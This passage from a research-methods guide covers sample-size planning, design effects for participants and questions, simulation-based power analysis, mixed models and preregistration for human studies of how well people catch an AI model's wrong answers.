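Small pilots estimate effects too noisily to determine how many participants the main study needs. Suppose counter-arguments really raise accuracy by 8 points, and a study with 200 participants has about a 90% chance of detecting this. In a pilot with 25 people per condition, the estimated effect has a standard error of 4.8 points. About one in five such pilots would show an effect below 4 points, and about one in five would show an effect above 12.

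Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, so a researcher who estimated the effect at 4 points would plan for 800 people, and one who estimated it at 12 points would plan for 89. With 89 people, the study would have about a 60% chance of detecting the true effect.

Smaller effects make this worse. Liu and Yamamoto collected 410 effects from leading political science journals and found a median of about 0.18 standard deviations in survey experiments. They think even this median is too high, because journals are more likely to publish large effects. A pilot of 50 participants has a standard error of about 0.28 standard deviations, which is larger than the median effect.

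The errors don't cancel out, because researchers tend to abandon studies whose pilots look disappointing. If the researcher in the running example can afford at most 400 people, they will go ahead only when the pilot shows an effect of at least 5.7 points, so they would abandon the study 31% of the time even though the effect is real. When they do go ahead, the pilot has usually exaggerated the effect, so the main study is too small and has an average power of only 73%. Overall, this procedure detects the effect about half the time, compared with about 90% if the researcher skipped the pilot and recruited 200 people.

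Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, call this *follow-up bias*. In their simulations, it left main studies underpowered even without publication bias. *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations* (2006) had already warned that researchers who rely on pilots in this way will most likely abandon worthwhile studies and run the rest with too few people.

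Sometimes the pilot adds almost nothing to the sample size calculation. Liu and Yamamoto consider a researcher who continues only if the pilot's effect is "promising", meaning between one and two standard errors from zero. With a pilot of 50 people and a target power of 80%, the formula then always gives a main sample of about 100 to 390 people, whatever the pilot tested, so the researcher could have calculated that range before recruiting anyone.

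### What to use instead

The researcher should decide the smallest effect worth detecting, and use the pilot only to estimate how much people vary. Sim (2019) makes the same distinction for medical trials in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, treating the standard deviation as something to measure and the target effect as a matter of judgement. In the running example, the researcher could ask how much accuracy would have to improve to justify making every user read a counter-argument.

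If the budget fixes the sample size, researchers can instead calculate the smallest effect the study is likely to detect. EGAP gives the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting as 2.8 times the standard error. With 100 people per condition and a standard deviation of 17 points, the standard error is 2.4 points, so the smallest detectable effect is 6.7 points. The study is too small if an improvement of 4 points would matter.

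Méndez and Such followed this approach. For most of their measures, they decided that the smallest effect that mattered was a medium-sized one, as defined by a common statistical convention. They then used simulations to find the sample they needed. They didn't base that decision on their pilots. Using a convention is less convincing than arguing from what users need, but it doesn't depend on a noisy result.

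*Pilot Studies*, from the US health research agency NCCIH, lists estimating effect sizes for power calculations as a common misuse of pilots. *A tutorial on pilot studies* is less strict. It accepts that a pilot can help with sample-size calculations when no earlier data exist, but warns that the pilot's estimated effect may be unrealistic.

A researcher with no better starting point than the pilot can use a cautious version of its estimate. *Sample Size Justification* describes *safeguard power*, which replaces the estimated effect with the lower end of its 60% confidence interval. For a pilot of 50 people that showed an effect of 8 points, the lower end is about 4 points, so the planned sample rises from 200 to roughly 800. The larger sample protects against an exaggerated estimate but may be far larger than the study needs. When the likely effect is very uncertain, *Sample Size Justification*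 suggests a sequential design, in which the researcher analyses the data at planned points and can stop early.

### Keeping pilot participants and pilot data out of the main study

The researcher should bar pilot participants, and anyone else who has already practised the task, from the main study. In the running example, pilot participants have also seen the correct answers at the end, so they would look unusually good at catching mistakes. Méndez and Such used Prolific's filters to automatically exclude everyone who had taken part in their pilots.

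Pilot data should usually stay out of the main analysis as well. Researchers often change the wording or the checks after the pilot, so the two groups of participants do different studies. More seriously, the researcher has already seen the pilot's results.

In *Pilot-Dropping Backfires*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) simulated research on an effect that doesn't exist, with 100 people per condition. On average, a researcher needs 4,000 participants to get one false positive. If the researcher starts with 25 people per condition and continues only if their results are significant, the number needed rises by about half, because so many pilots are dropped. Dropping weak pilots is therefore an inefficient way to produce false positives. It is much more dangerous to analyse a pilot in many ways until something looks promising, then add more people and repeat the promising analysis on everyone.

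Suppose counter-arguments have no effect, but a researcher finds an analysis in which a pilot of 50 people shows an 8-point gain. They recruit another 150 people and combine the data. The pilot makes up a quarter of the sample, so the combined estimate will average 2 points instead of zero. The chance of a significant result in favour of counter-arguments rises from 2.5% to about 10%.

The one exception is an *internal pilot*, which is the first part of the main study and whose data can enter the final analysis. Checking the counts after the first 20 participants is a small internal pilot. The researcher should preregister the check, look only at things like timing, dropout and missing data, and not compare the conditions. If the check leads to any change in what participants see, the first 20 become ordinary pilot participants, and the researcher has to replace them.

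## Setting the numbers of participants, questions and answers per question

In the running example, 200 people each answer 12 questions, but the resulting 2,400 judgements are less informative than 2,400 independent ones. Someone who is good at spotting mistakes will do well on most of their 12 questions, so their twelfth answer adds less information than a first answer from someone new. Answers to the same question also resemble each other, because nearly everyone gets the easy questions right.

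### What twelve answers from one person are worth

The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between people. It would be 0 if everyone were equally accurate and 1 if each person were either always right or always wrong. When each person gives k answers, clustering multiplies the variance of the average by the *design effect*:

1 + (k − 1)ρ

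The formula contains k − 1 because each answer is correlated with the k − 1 other answers from the same person. With 12 answers per person and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1.55, so the 2,400 judgements are equivalent to about 1,550 independent ones (2,400 ÷ 1.55).

Even a correlation of 0.05 between judgements by the same person reduces the effective sample size far more when a few people give all the judgements. If 20 people answered all 120 questions, the design effect would be 6.95, and their 2,400 judgements would provide only as much information as about 345 independent ones. In simulations based on their Prolific ratings, Steen and Markert found that statistical power dropped sharply when only a few people took part.

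### The precision of the difference between conditions

The design effect deals only with clustering by participant. To include the questions as well, the researcher can calculate the variance of the difference between the two conditions:

2σ²_P/n + 2σ²_E/(nk) + ω²/Q

| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| n | Usable participants per condition | 100 |
| k | Questions each participant answers | 12 |
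| Q | Questions in the whole study | 120 |
| σ²_P | Variance of accuracy between people | 0.01 |
| σ²_E | Remaining variance of a single judgement | 0.20 |
| ω² | Variance of the counter-arguments' effect across questions | 0.01 |

The first term reflects which people happen to be in each condition, and the second reflects the remaining chance variation in their answers. Both contain a 2 because each condition has its own participants. Question difficulty does not appear because it cancels out when both conditions use the same questions. The third term is needed because counter-arguments may help more on some questions than on others, so a different set of 120 questions would give a somewhat different average effect.

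In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) classify designs by whether each participant and each question appears in one condition or both, and whether different participants answer the same questions. The running example is ten copies of a design they call NCC, one for each batch. Each participant is in one condition, each question appears in both, and everyone assigned the same batch answers the same questions.

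With the values in the table, the three terms are 0.00020, 0.00033 and 0.00008. Their sum is about 0.00062, and its square root is the standard error, 2.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 2.8, as before, gives a smallest detectable effect of about 7 points.

The values of σ²_P and σ²_E are reasonable guesses. A judgement is either right or wrong, so at 70% accuracy its total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, those differences account for 0.01 of the variance, leaving 0.20. The ratio 0.01/0.21 also gives the ρ of about 0.05.

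The value of ω² is harder to guess. A value of 0.01 means the effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across questions, so counter-arguments that raised accuracy by 8 points on average would still lower it on about a fifth of the questions.

The researcher can also rearrange the formula to find how many participants each condition needs to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size Δ:

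n = 2(σ²_P + σ²_E/k) / ((Δ/2.8)² − ω²/Q)

Detecting an effect of 8 points takes 73 people per condition, 6 points takes 142, and 4 points takes 442. Halving the effect from 8 to 4 points multiplies the required sample by six, but the sample would only quadruple if the effect were the same on every question.

### A limit that more participants cannot remove

If the study had only 12 questions in all, everyone would answer the same ones. The third term would then be ten times as large, and the smallest detectable effect would rise to about 10 points. Recruiting more people wouldn't help much:

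| Participants per condition | Smallest detectable effect, 12 questions | Smallest detectable effect, 120 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.2 points | 9.5 points |
| 100 | 10.4 points | 7.0 points |
| 200 | 9.3 points | 5.2 points |
| 1,000 | 8.3 points | 3.3 points |
| No limit | 8.1 points | 2.6 points |

As n grows, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but ω²/Q stays the same. With 12 questions, the standard error can't fall below 2.9 points, however many participants there are. This also limits power. *Power contours* (2019) explains that the limit depends on the number of items (here, questions) and how much they vary, and that it would apply even with an infinite number of participants.

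*Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language production* (2024) found the same pattern in speech production. Its simulations suggest that an online experiment would reach 80% power with 90 items and about 80 participants. With 20 or 40 items, power stayed well below 80% even with 96 participants.

Ignoring ω² in the analysis can also produce false positives. Suppose counter-arguments help on some questions and hurt on others, but have no average effect across all the questions the researcher could have asked. With 12 questions and 100 people per condition, a test that allows only for differences between people would find a significant effect 22% of the time. With 1,000 people per condition, the rate would be 63%, because adding people makes the estimate more precise only for those 12 questions. With 120 questions, the rates would be 7% with 100 people per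 condition and 22% with 1,000. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) warns that the false-positive rate can approach 100% as the number of participants grows.

The third term is needed even if the 120 questions weren't drawn at random from a larger set. *Choosing the correlation structure* argues that it's enough that the researcher could have chosen other questions. The term can be left out only if the conclusion is about the exact questions used, as when a company wants to know whether a warning works on the 12 fixed messages that its product displays.

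### More people or longer sessions

For a given number of answers, recruiting more people is better than asking each person more questions. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* reaches the same conclusion for psychology experiments in general. In the running example, doubling the number of participants would lower the smallest detectable effect from 7.0 to 5.2 points. Doubling the questions per person to 24 would lower it only to 5.9, and the longer session might tire people.

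Researchers also pay for the time each new participant spends reading the consent form and instructions. The web tool that accompanies *Power contours* counts the cost of recruiting each person as a number of extra trials, then searches for the cheapest design that reaches 80% power.

Suppose each participant in the running example spends three minutes on preliminaries and one minute on each question. For the same total time, the best session length would be about eight questions, with 136 people per condition. This would lower the smallest detectable effect only from 7.0 to 6.8 points, so the researcher can choose the session length for practical reasons.

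Showing each participant both conditions, with six questions in each, would further reduce the number of participants needed. Differences in people's overall accuracy would cancel out, as differences in question difficulty already do, and only differences in how much each person benefits would still affect the comparison. If those differences have a variance of 0.01, the same 200 people could detect an effect of about 6 points, which would take about 280 people in separate groups. This design is worthwhile only if the order effects described earlier are small.

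### Choosing an outcome the study can detect

These calculations are for overall accuracy, which is not very sensitive to how well people catch mistakes because only a quarter of the assistant's answers are wrong. If counter-arguments don't change how people treat the right answers, the share of wrong answers they catch would have to rise by 32 percentage points to raise overall accuracy by 8 points.

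Analysing the wrong answers separately is more sensitive, even though there are fewer of them. The study has 30 wrong answers and each participant judges three, so Q = 30 and k = 3. People probably differ more in how suspicious they are than in overall accuracy, so a standard deviation of 20 points between people seems reasonable. With the other values unchanged, the study could detect an increase of about 14 points in the share of wrong answers caught.

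The researcher still needs to analyse the right answers as well, in case counter-arguments make people reject more of those too.

### More questions or more answers to each

Researchers disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on many questions or on many answers to each one.

Riley and colleagues recommend a single rating per item. Using their translation ratings, they compared studies in which one translator rated each document with studies that had two translators per document but half as many documents. The single-rated studies were consistently more likely to give the same ranking of translation systems when repeated. Their raters were professionals, and their data had only three ratings per item, so they couldn't test larger numbers.

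Steen and Markert came to the same conclusion with crowd workers. For the same number of judgements, giving each person different documents always had more statistical power than asking several people to judge the same ones. People often disagreed about individual summaries, with agreement scores of 0.18 to 0.43 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but these disagreements largely averaged out. When the researchers split the data into two halves with no people or documents in common, the average scores of the five sources of summaries correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 between the halves.

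In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reliable results than spreading the same budget over more items. They simulated one model that matched human ratings and another that was slightly worse, and tested whether a study could tell them apart.

That result depended on the metric. One metric was the gap between a model's average rating of an item and people's average rating. Extra ratings make both averages more precise, so they improve the comparison. Another counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average. Small errors in the averages often don't change which model is closer, so adding items was better for this metric.

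Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found a similar split when answers fall into categories. They simulated toxicity ratings of social media comments, with the same number of answers per comment from people and from each model. They measured accuracy as the share of comments on which a model's most common answer matched people's most common answer. *Total variation* instead compares the full split of answers, such as 60% "toxic" and 40% "not toxic". With a budget of 2,500 ratings, the better model came out ahead this often:

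| Comments | Ratings per comment | Ahead on accuracy | Ahead on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1 | 86% | 86% |
| 250 | 10 | 65% | 77% |
| 25 | 100 | 41% | 82% |
| 10 | 250 | 23% | 87% |

For accuracy, more ratings per comment made the difference between the models harder to detect. Taking the most common of many answers hides the worse model's random errors, which narrows the accuracy gap, and using fewer comments adds noise. For total variation, many ratings per comment helped because a few answers aren't enough to estimate a 60–40 split. The smallest budget that gave a significant result was 1,000 ratings for total variation, with 120 per comment, and 2,500 ratings for accuracy, with one per comment.

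But at 120 ratings per comment, 1,000 ratings cover only about eight comments. Eight are enough in the simulation because the worse model answers every comment with the same proportion of noise, which is like having a small ω². A real model might do badly only on sarcasm or slang, and eight comments could easily include neither. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't explore other kinds of noise.

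These simulations also treated each answer as if it came from a different person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by resampling real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. In one dataset, the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, much as in the running example. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 when the metric was accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 when it was based on the full split of answers.

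The best number of ratings per comment was still one for accuracy, but for the other metric it rose from 9 to 20. The best number also depended on the type of material. For a set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, 40 ratings per conversation worked best even for accuracy.

Advice to collect more answers per question can also amount to advice to recruit more people. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed human evaluations from a 2019 conference on language processing. Over half of the experiments had three ratings per item, and the most common total number of raters was also three. A typical study with three raters and 100 items had too little power unless the systems differed by at least a fifth of the rating scale. Card and colleagues recommended more workers per item. When the same three people rate everything,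 adding workers per item is the only way to add people, but the running example already has 100 people per condition.

The running example compares averages, so its researcher should favour more questions. With 100 people per condition and 12 answers each, these are the options:

| Questions | Answers per question in each condition | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50 | 8.6 points |
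| 120 | 10 | 7.0 points |
| 1,200 | 1 | 6.5 points |

Writing another 1,080 questions and counter-arguments for half a point is hardly worthwhile, so 120 is a sensible number.

A researcher who wants to know which of the assistant's mistakes people miss most often, or how much people disagree about a question, needs more answers per question. If half of all people would catch a particular mistake, an estimate of that share from 10 answers has a standard error of 16 percentage points, and 40 answers reduce it to 8.

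### Simulating the study before running it

The formula assumes that every cell is full and everyone responds as intended. A simulation can include dropouts, careless participants and the actual analysis. Card and colleagues describe the basic method, which is to generate many artificial datasets with a known effect, analyse each one, and count how often the analysis detects the effect. For the running example, the steps are:

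1. Choose the effect, such as people catching 62% of wrong answers with counter-arguments and 30% without, while accepting 90% of right answers in both conditions.
2. Create 120 artificial questions, 90 with right AI answers and 30 with wrong ones. Give each its own difficulty and its own response to counter-arguments.
3. Create artificial participants who differ in accuracy and in how readily they accept the assistant's answers. Make a few of them careless, have a few consult a chatbot, and have a few leave early.
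4. Apply the attention checks and the exclusion rule, assign those who remain to the real batches and conditions, and generate their answers.
5. Run the planned analysis and record the estimated effect and its p-value.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at least 1,000 times. The power is the share of runs with a significant effect in the right direction.

With 1,000 simulation runs, an estimated power of 80% is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. If 5% of the participants in the analysis are careless and answer at random, an 8-point effect shrinks to 7.6 points, and power falls from about 90% to 86%.

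The planned analysis in step 5 would normally be a *mixed model*, a regression that allows for differences among participants and among questions, treating both as samples from larger populations. The data file needs one row per judgement. In the notation of the statistics program R, the model could be:

`correct ~ condition * ai_right + (ai_right | participant) + (condition | question)`

The first part estimates the effect of counter-arguments separately for right and wrong AI answers. The participant part accounts for differences in people's accuracy and in how readily they accept what the assistant tells them. The question part accounts for differences in difficulty and in how much counter-arguments help, which is the variation that ω² measures.

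It is important to include `ai_right` in the model. In the invented results at the start, counter-arguments raised accuracy by 30 points on wrong answers and lowered it by 10 on right ones. Without `ai_right`, this gap would count as random variation between questions, which would raise ω² from 0.01 to about 0.04 and the smallest detectable effect from 7.0 to 8.2 points. The researcher can still calculate the overall effect when `ai_right` is included, by weighting the right answers by three-quarters and the wrong ones by a quarter, because every batch has that mix.

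The researcher should also run the simulation with the effect set to zero. About 5% of the runs should still be significant, and a much higher rate means that the analysis is ignoring some of the variation. Since σ²_P and ω² are both guesses, it makes sense to repeat the simulations with larger values and plan for a pessimistic but plausible combination.

Simpler designs allow quicker methods than simulation. *Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (2024) gives a sample-size formula that accounts for both participants and items. In tests of samples designed to have 90% power, the actual power was between 87.8% and 90.2%. Murayama, Usami and Sakaki offer a method that needs little more than a test statistic from a similar earlier study. They recommend it for researchers with limited information, and acknowledge that it handles fewer designs than simulation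 does.

### From usable participants to recruits

The calculation gives the number of usable participants needed, which the researcher first has to round up so that each batch gets the same number of people. The running example needs 142 people per condition to detect an effect of 6 points. With ten batches, this rounds up to 150 per condition (15 per batch), or 300 in total.

The next step is to divide the number of usable participants needed by the share of people who stay at each stage. In the participant flow table above, 200 of the 250 people who gave consent (80%) finished and entered the main analysis, so getting 300 usable participants would take about 375 people who start the study.

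Fewer people receive full payment, because those who leave early or fail the quiz twice return the study. At the earlier rate of 222 payments per 200 usable participants, the researcher would pay about 333 people, or about $1,300 in total instead of $866. A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of these rates, so the budget should allow for worse ones.

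## Preregistering the analysis and handling departures from it

Once the sample size is settled, the researcher can write the preregistration. Its main purpose is to keep the results from influencing how the researcher analyses the data.

Suppose counter-arguments have no effect, and the researcher compares the two conditions separately in five age groups. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. The groups contain different people, so the tests are independent, and the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If the researcher reports only the significant age group, readers will think there was a single test with a 5% chance of a false positive.

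Tests that reuse the same people, such as the main comparison under two exclusion rules, each add less to the risk of a false positive, but researchers can try many more of them. Checking the result during recruitment also raises that risk. A researcher who tests after every 40 participants, and stops as soon as the result is significant, has about a 14% chance of a false positive by the time 200 people have taken part.

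Preregistration allows all of this, but it makes the number of planned tests public so that the researcher or a reader can correct for it. Testing each of the five age groups at the 1% level, for example, brings the overall chance of a false positive back down to 4.9%.

### What to put in the record

*Human-uplift studies* measure how much access to an AI system improves what people can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, notes that the field has no standards of its own for these studies. It suggests borrowing from other fields, including the templates of the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted, and the American Economic Association's trial registry. For the running example, the record could look like this:

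| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main hypothesis | Counter-arguments change the share of correct judgements. Two-sided test at the 5% level. |
| Secondary hypotheses | People catch more of the wrong answers. People reject more of the right answers. |
| Primary outcome | Share of all 12 judgements that are correct |
| Assignment | After the checks, software places each person in the combination of batch and condition with the fewest people, breaking ties at random. |
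| Exclusion rule | Exclude anyone who fails the quiz twice or fails the instructed item. Both come before assignment. |
| Stopping rule | Recruit until each of the 20 combinations has ten people who finished, or until 267 people have been paid. Do not compare the conditions before then. |
| Model | Logistic mixed model with condition, whether the assistant was right, and their interaction. Participants vary in accuracy and in how readily they accept answers. Questions vary in difficulty and in how much counter-arguments help. |
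| Fallback | If the model fails, simplify it in the order listed below. |
| Multiple tests | Holm's correction for the two secondary hypotheses |
| Exploratory | Differences by age, subject or reading time, and anything else not listed |

A preregistration is specific enough if two people working from it separately would write the same analysis. "We will exclude inattentive participants" is too vague to meet that standard. An exact rule also lets readers check whether the researchers followed it. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), which tested how people respond to synthetic video, excluded 27 of 360 Prolific participants from its first study under preregistered quality criteria.

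Naming one primary outcome matters because the study could easily produce a mixed result, like the invented one in the first section. Without a record of that choice, a researcher could present the rise in mistakes caught as the main finding and mention the extra rejections of right answers only briefly.

*Holm's correction* compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold. With two secondary hypotheses, the smaller p-value must be below 2.5% and the larger one below 5%.

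The fallback is easy to forget. Software fits a mixed model by searching for the best values step by step, and the model *fails to converge* if the search ends without finding them. In a *singular fit*, the software estimates some of the variation as zero or a correlation as perfect, usually because there are too few data for such a detailed model. The researcher then has to simplify the model, and different simplifications can give different p-values. The running example could register this order:

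1. Drop the correlations between the random effects.
2. Drop the differences between people in how readily they accept answers.
3. Compare participants' scores with a t-test.

The model keeps the differences between questions in how much counter-arguments help until the last fallback step, because ignoring them would raise the false-positive rate, here to about 7%. In earlier parts of *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of AI agents, the mixed model did not converge, so the researchers switched to their registered fallback.

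### Rules for suspected AI responses

A rule about AI use needs the same precision. Suppose the plan is to remove responses that appear non-human, based on flags from the survey software, the platform and a few custom questions. That leaves the researcher to decide later whether one flag is enough and what to do when the tools disagree.

A plan can also leave the choice of sample open. For example, the researcher might plan to exclude participants who misunderstood the instructions only if doing so makes a "meaningful" difference to the results. This commits the researcher to running both analyses. But unless the plan defines "meaningful" with a number, the researcher can pick the main sample after seeing which one gives the better result. It is safer to name the main sample in advance and report the other as a check.

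In the running example, the preregistration could define a flagged participant as anyone who fails Prolific's bot check, pastes their final explanation, or admits to using another AI tool. Only the secondary analysis excludes flagged participants, and the researcher reports how many were flagged in each condition.

Signs recorded before assignment could go into the main exclusion rule instead, but signs recorded afterward should not, because the conditions may have affected them. Detection tools change, so the record should name the tool and its settings, and the researcher should save the flags it produced at the time.

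### Two preregistered studies of AI oversight

Recchia and colleagues preregistered both of the studies on which the running example is loosely based. In the first, 192 Prolific participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants made a first guess, talked to the model, then revised their answer. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. The researchers registered eight hypotheses:

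| Prediction | p-value | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People give the correct answer a higher probability after talking to the AI | < 0.001 | Yes |
| 2. They are more accurate afterwards than before | < 0.001 | Yes |
| 3. They are more accurate than the AI alone | 0.007 | No, they did worse |
| 4. They move towards the AI's answer | < 0.001 | Yes |
| 5. They move less when the AI is wrong | 0.02 | Yes |
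| 6. Reading both arguments increases the gain in probability | 0.38 | No |
| 7. Reading both arguments increases the gain in accuracy | 0.43 | No |
| 8. Reading both arguments makes people better at moving less when the AI is wrong | 0.48 | No |

Recchia and colleagues predicted that people working with an AI model would score higher than the model alone, as earlier research had found. Instead, their participants scored 71% with the model's help, and the model alone scored 75%. Because they had preregistered the prediction, they couldn't quietly drop it or claim to have expected the opposite.

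The list also lets readers correct for the number of tests. If none of the effects existed and the tests were independent, eight tests at the 5% level would have a 34% chance of producing at least one false positive. After Holm's correction for eight tests, the result for the fifth prediction (p = 0.02) would no longer be significant, but the results for the other three supported predictions would be.

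The models that Recchia and colleagues planned were too detailed for the data. Two failed to converge and two more gave singular fits. The researchers reported what they could from these models and added simpler versions that treat one person's four answers as if four people had given them. Both versions led to the same conclusion on every hypothesis where both ran, but only the simpler version worked for the two hypotheses about changes in accuracy.

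The researchers disclosed an error in their registered models, which nested participants within a condition that was also a fixed effect. They had also hoped to recruit only people who had no professional experience in law or medicine and had already taken a reasoning test. Too many people dropped out of a 20-person pilot, so they opened the study to a wider group they had registered as a backup. The wider group probably included few experts, because participants' first guesses were only 55% correct.

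One unregistered result is especially relevant to the running example. When the AI was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who had not (p < 0.001). This is promising, but it came from an exploratory analysis after the registered comparisons of the two groups had found no significant difference. A new study could register it as the main hypothesis.

For the second study, Recchia and colleagues cut the list to three hypotheses, partly to reduce the risk of false positives. They recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. The researchers predicted that this guidance would:

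- raise the number of correct answers
- raise the final probability that people gave to the correct answer
- increase how much that probability rose from their first guess

The main test of each hypothesis was a simple comparison of participants' averages, which can't fail to converge. The mixed model was secondary, and the registration included conditions for switching to simpler versions of it.

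The researchers had planned two waves, of 70 and 36 people. Three people in the first wave dropped out, so the waves ended up with 67 and 39. Between the waves, the researchers changed the instructions and the pay. People in the first wave earned $17.50 per question, with an optional $100 for explaining their reasoning. People in the second wave earned the same basic rate, but they had to explain their reasoning and earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. They also no longer had to use the full 20 minutes if they had reached a conclusion sooner.

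| Participants | Accuracy with guidance | Accuracy without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 106 | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
| First wave | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Second wave | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |

None of the three registered comparisons was significant. In the first wave alone, people with guidance did significantly worse on all three measures. Someone who stopped there could have published a paper claiming that AI guidance harms people's judgement. But the three measures overlap heavily, so they are not independent evidence. The difference between the waves is also uncertain. The published averages imply a p-value of about 0.15 for that difference, using the final probability given to the correct answer on the log-odds scale. Recchia and colleagues labelled the split by wave as exploratory.

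The overall result is null but informative. The study had a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four questions out of 48, or about eight percentage points. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to +1 points, so a benefit that large is very unlikely.

The registered mixed model showed a small disadvantage for the guidance group (p = 0.010), but the main test of the same prediction, a simple comparison, gave p = 0.09. The results probably differ because the model accounted for differences in participants' overall level but not in how much they improved, and so left out some of the clustering in their answers. Its standard error was 0.060, while the spread of individual participants' improvements implies about 0.094. The researchers had named the simple comparison as primary, so readers know to give it priority.

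In the shorter conference version, Recchia and colleagues call the first study a "preliminary experiment". They report that people who had not read both arguments did significantly worse than the AI (69% against 75%), while those who had read both did not do significantly worse (73%). The registered test of the seventh hypothesis compared the two groups directly and found no significant difference, so these results do not show that the arguments helped.

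### Departing from the plan

Some departures improve a study. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, discusses five situations in which researchers may need one. In the running example, they could look like this:

| Situation | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | The survey site crashes and 15 people lose half their answers | Replace them, then repeat the analysis with their partial answers |
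| Error in the plan | The answer key is wrong for one question | Correct it and report the result with and without that question |
| Missing information | Someone takes part twice, and no rule covers this | Keep only the first attempt |
| An untested statistical assumption fails | Answers to different questions in a batch turn out to influence each other | Add a term for the batch and report both models |
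| A supporting assumption proves false | Careful readers often miss one of the easy items because it is ambiguous | Leave that item out of the secondary analysis |

Lakens proposes judging each departure by its effect on the validity of the conclusion and on the *severity* of the test. A claim would probably fail a severe test if it were false. Correcting a wrong answer key makes the conclusion more valid and gives the researcher little room to steer the result. Choosing a new exclusion rule after seeing the results makes the test less severe, because it gives the researcher another chance at a significant result. Jeboda and colleagues' decision to loosen their rule for one condition is harder to judge, because they had a good reason but the change affected the groups unequally.

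A preregistration is easy to change before the researcher has seen any data. On the PsychArchives repository, the researcher submits a new version with a brief description of the changes, according to *Update your preregistration*. The new version gets its own timestamp, and the old one stays on the record.

After that, the researcher should list every departure in the paper. The Leibniz Institute for Psychology's *Deviation Template* is a structured form for this. For each change, readers need to know what the researcher planned, what they did instead, why, and how much of the data they had seen at the time. If the original analysis is still possible, the paper should report its result beside the new one. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* has a useful table listing every registered analysis, even those with no recorded deviation.

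Researchers broadly accept disclosed departures from a preregistered plan, but some would allow any change and others only narrow ones. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 83% of experimental economists supported departures if the researcher disclosed them. The paper treats an unplanned analysis as selectively reported, because the decision to report it may depend on the data, and offers a statistical correction for this selection.

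A registered test keeps its original error rate as long as its assumptions hold, even if the researcher also reports a new analysis. Reporting both therefore greatly weakens the objection that allowing departures defeats the purpose of preregistration. Critics who raise it argue that nobody knows the true false-positive rate if a researcher can change the test after seeing the data. The objection is strong when the new analysis replaces the registered one.

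### Whether preregistration works

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) cites early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, as expected if reporting is less selective. But the results depend on what researchers register and whether anyone checks it.

Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomized trials in 15 economics journals. They looked for signs of *p-hacking* (adjusting or selecting analyses to reach significance) and of journals favouring significant results. One such sign is an excess of results just past a significance threshold. Of the 83 preregistered articles, 44 had a detailed analysis plan and 39 did not. Registration alone made no detectable difference, but articles with a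 plan showed less of both problems, at least around the 5% threshold. Careful researchers may be more likely to write plans, so requiring plans from everyone might help less than this comparison suggests.

*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. The share of positive results was nearly the same in both groups (69% and 68%). Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, but not significantly so. The preregistered studies were more likely to include a power analysis (55% compared with 23%) and had larger samples (a median of 216 compared with 116). Writing the plan may have prompted researchers to think about sample size, but more careful researchers may also have chosen to preregister.

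Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, found a much larger difference in parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities. They examined a registry whose administrators review each plan for a confirmatory study and ask for changes to almost all of them. Researchers found support for 16% of the hypotheses registered there, compared with 46.6% in unregistered studies from the same journals. If psychic abilities don't exist, about 5% of hypotheses should find support by chance, so the reviewed studies came closer to what most scientists would expect. The two groups of studies may differ in other ways, and Watt helped found the registry.

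Preregistration may work mainly when the plan is detailed and someone scrutinises it, which would reconcile these findings. A researcher without access to a reviewed registry can get some of the benefit by asking a colleague to write the analysis code from the plan alone, because any question the colleague has to ask reveals a gap in the plan.

Researchers also often depart from their plans without disclosing it. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies published in *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Two followed their plans in every respect examined, and one disclosed all its departures. Each of the other 24 had at least one departure that it did not fully disclose. Undisclosed changes affected the exclusion criteria in 12 studies and the statistical analysis in 13.

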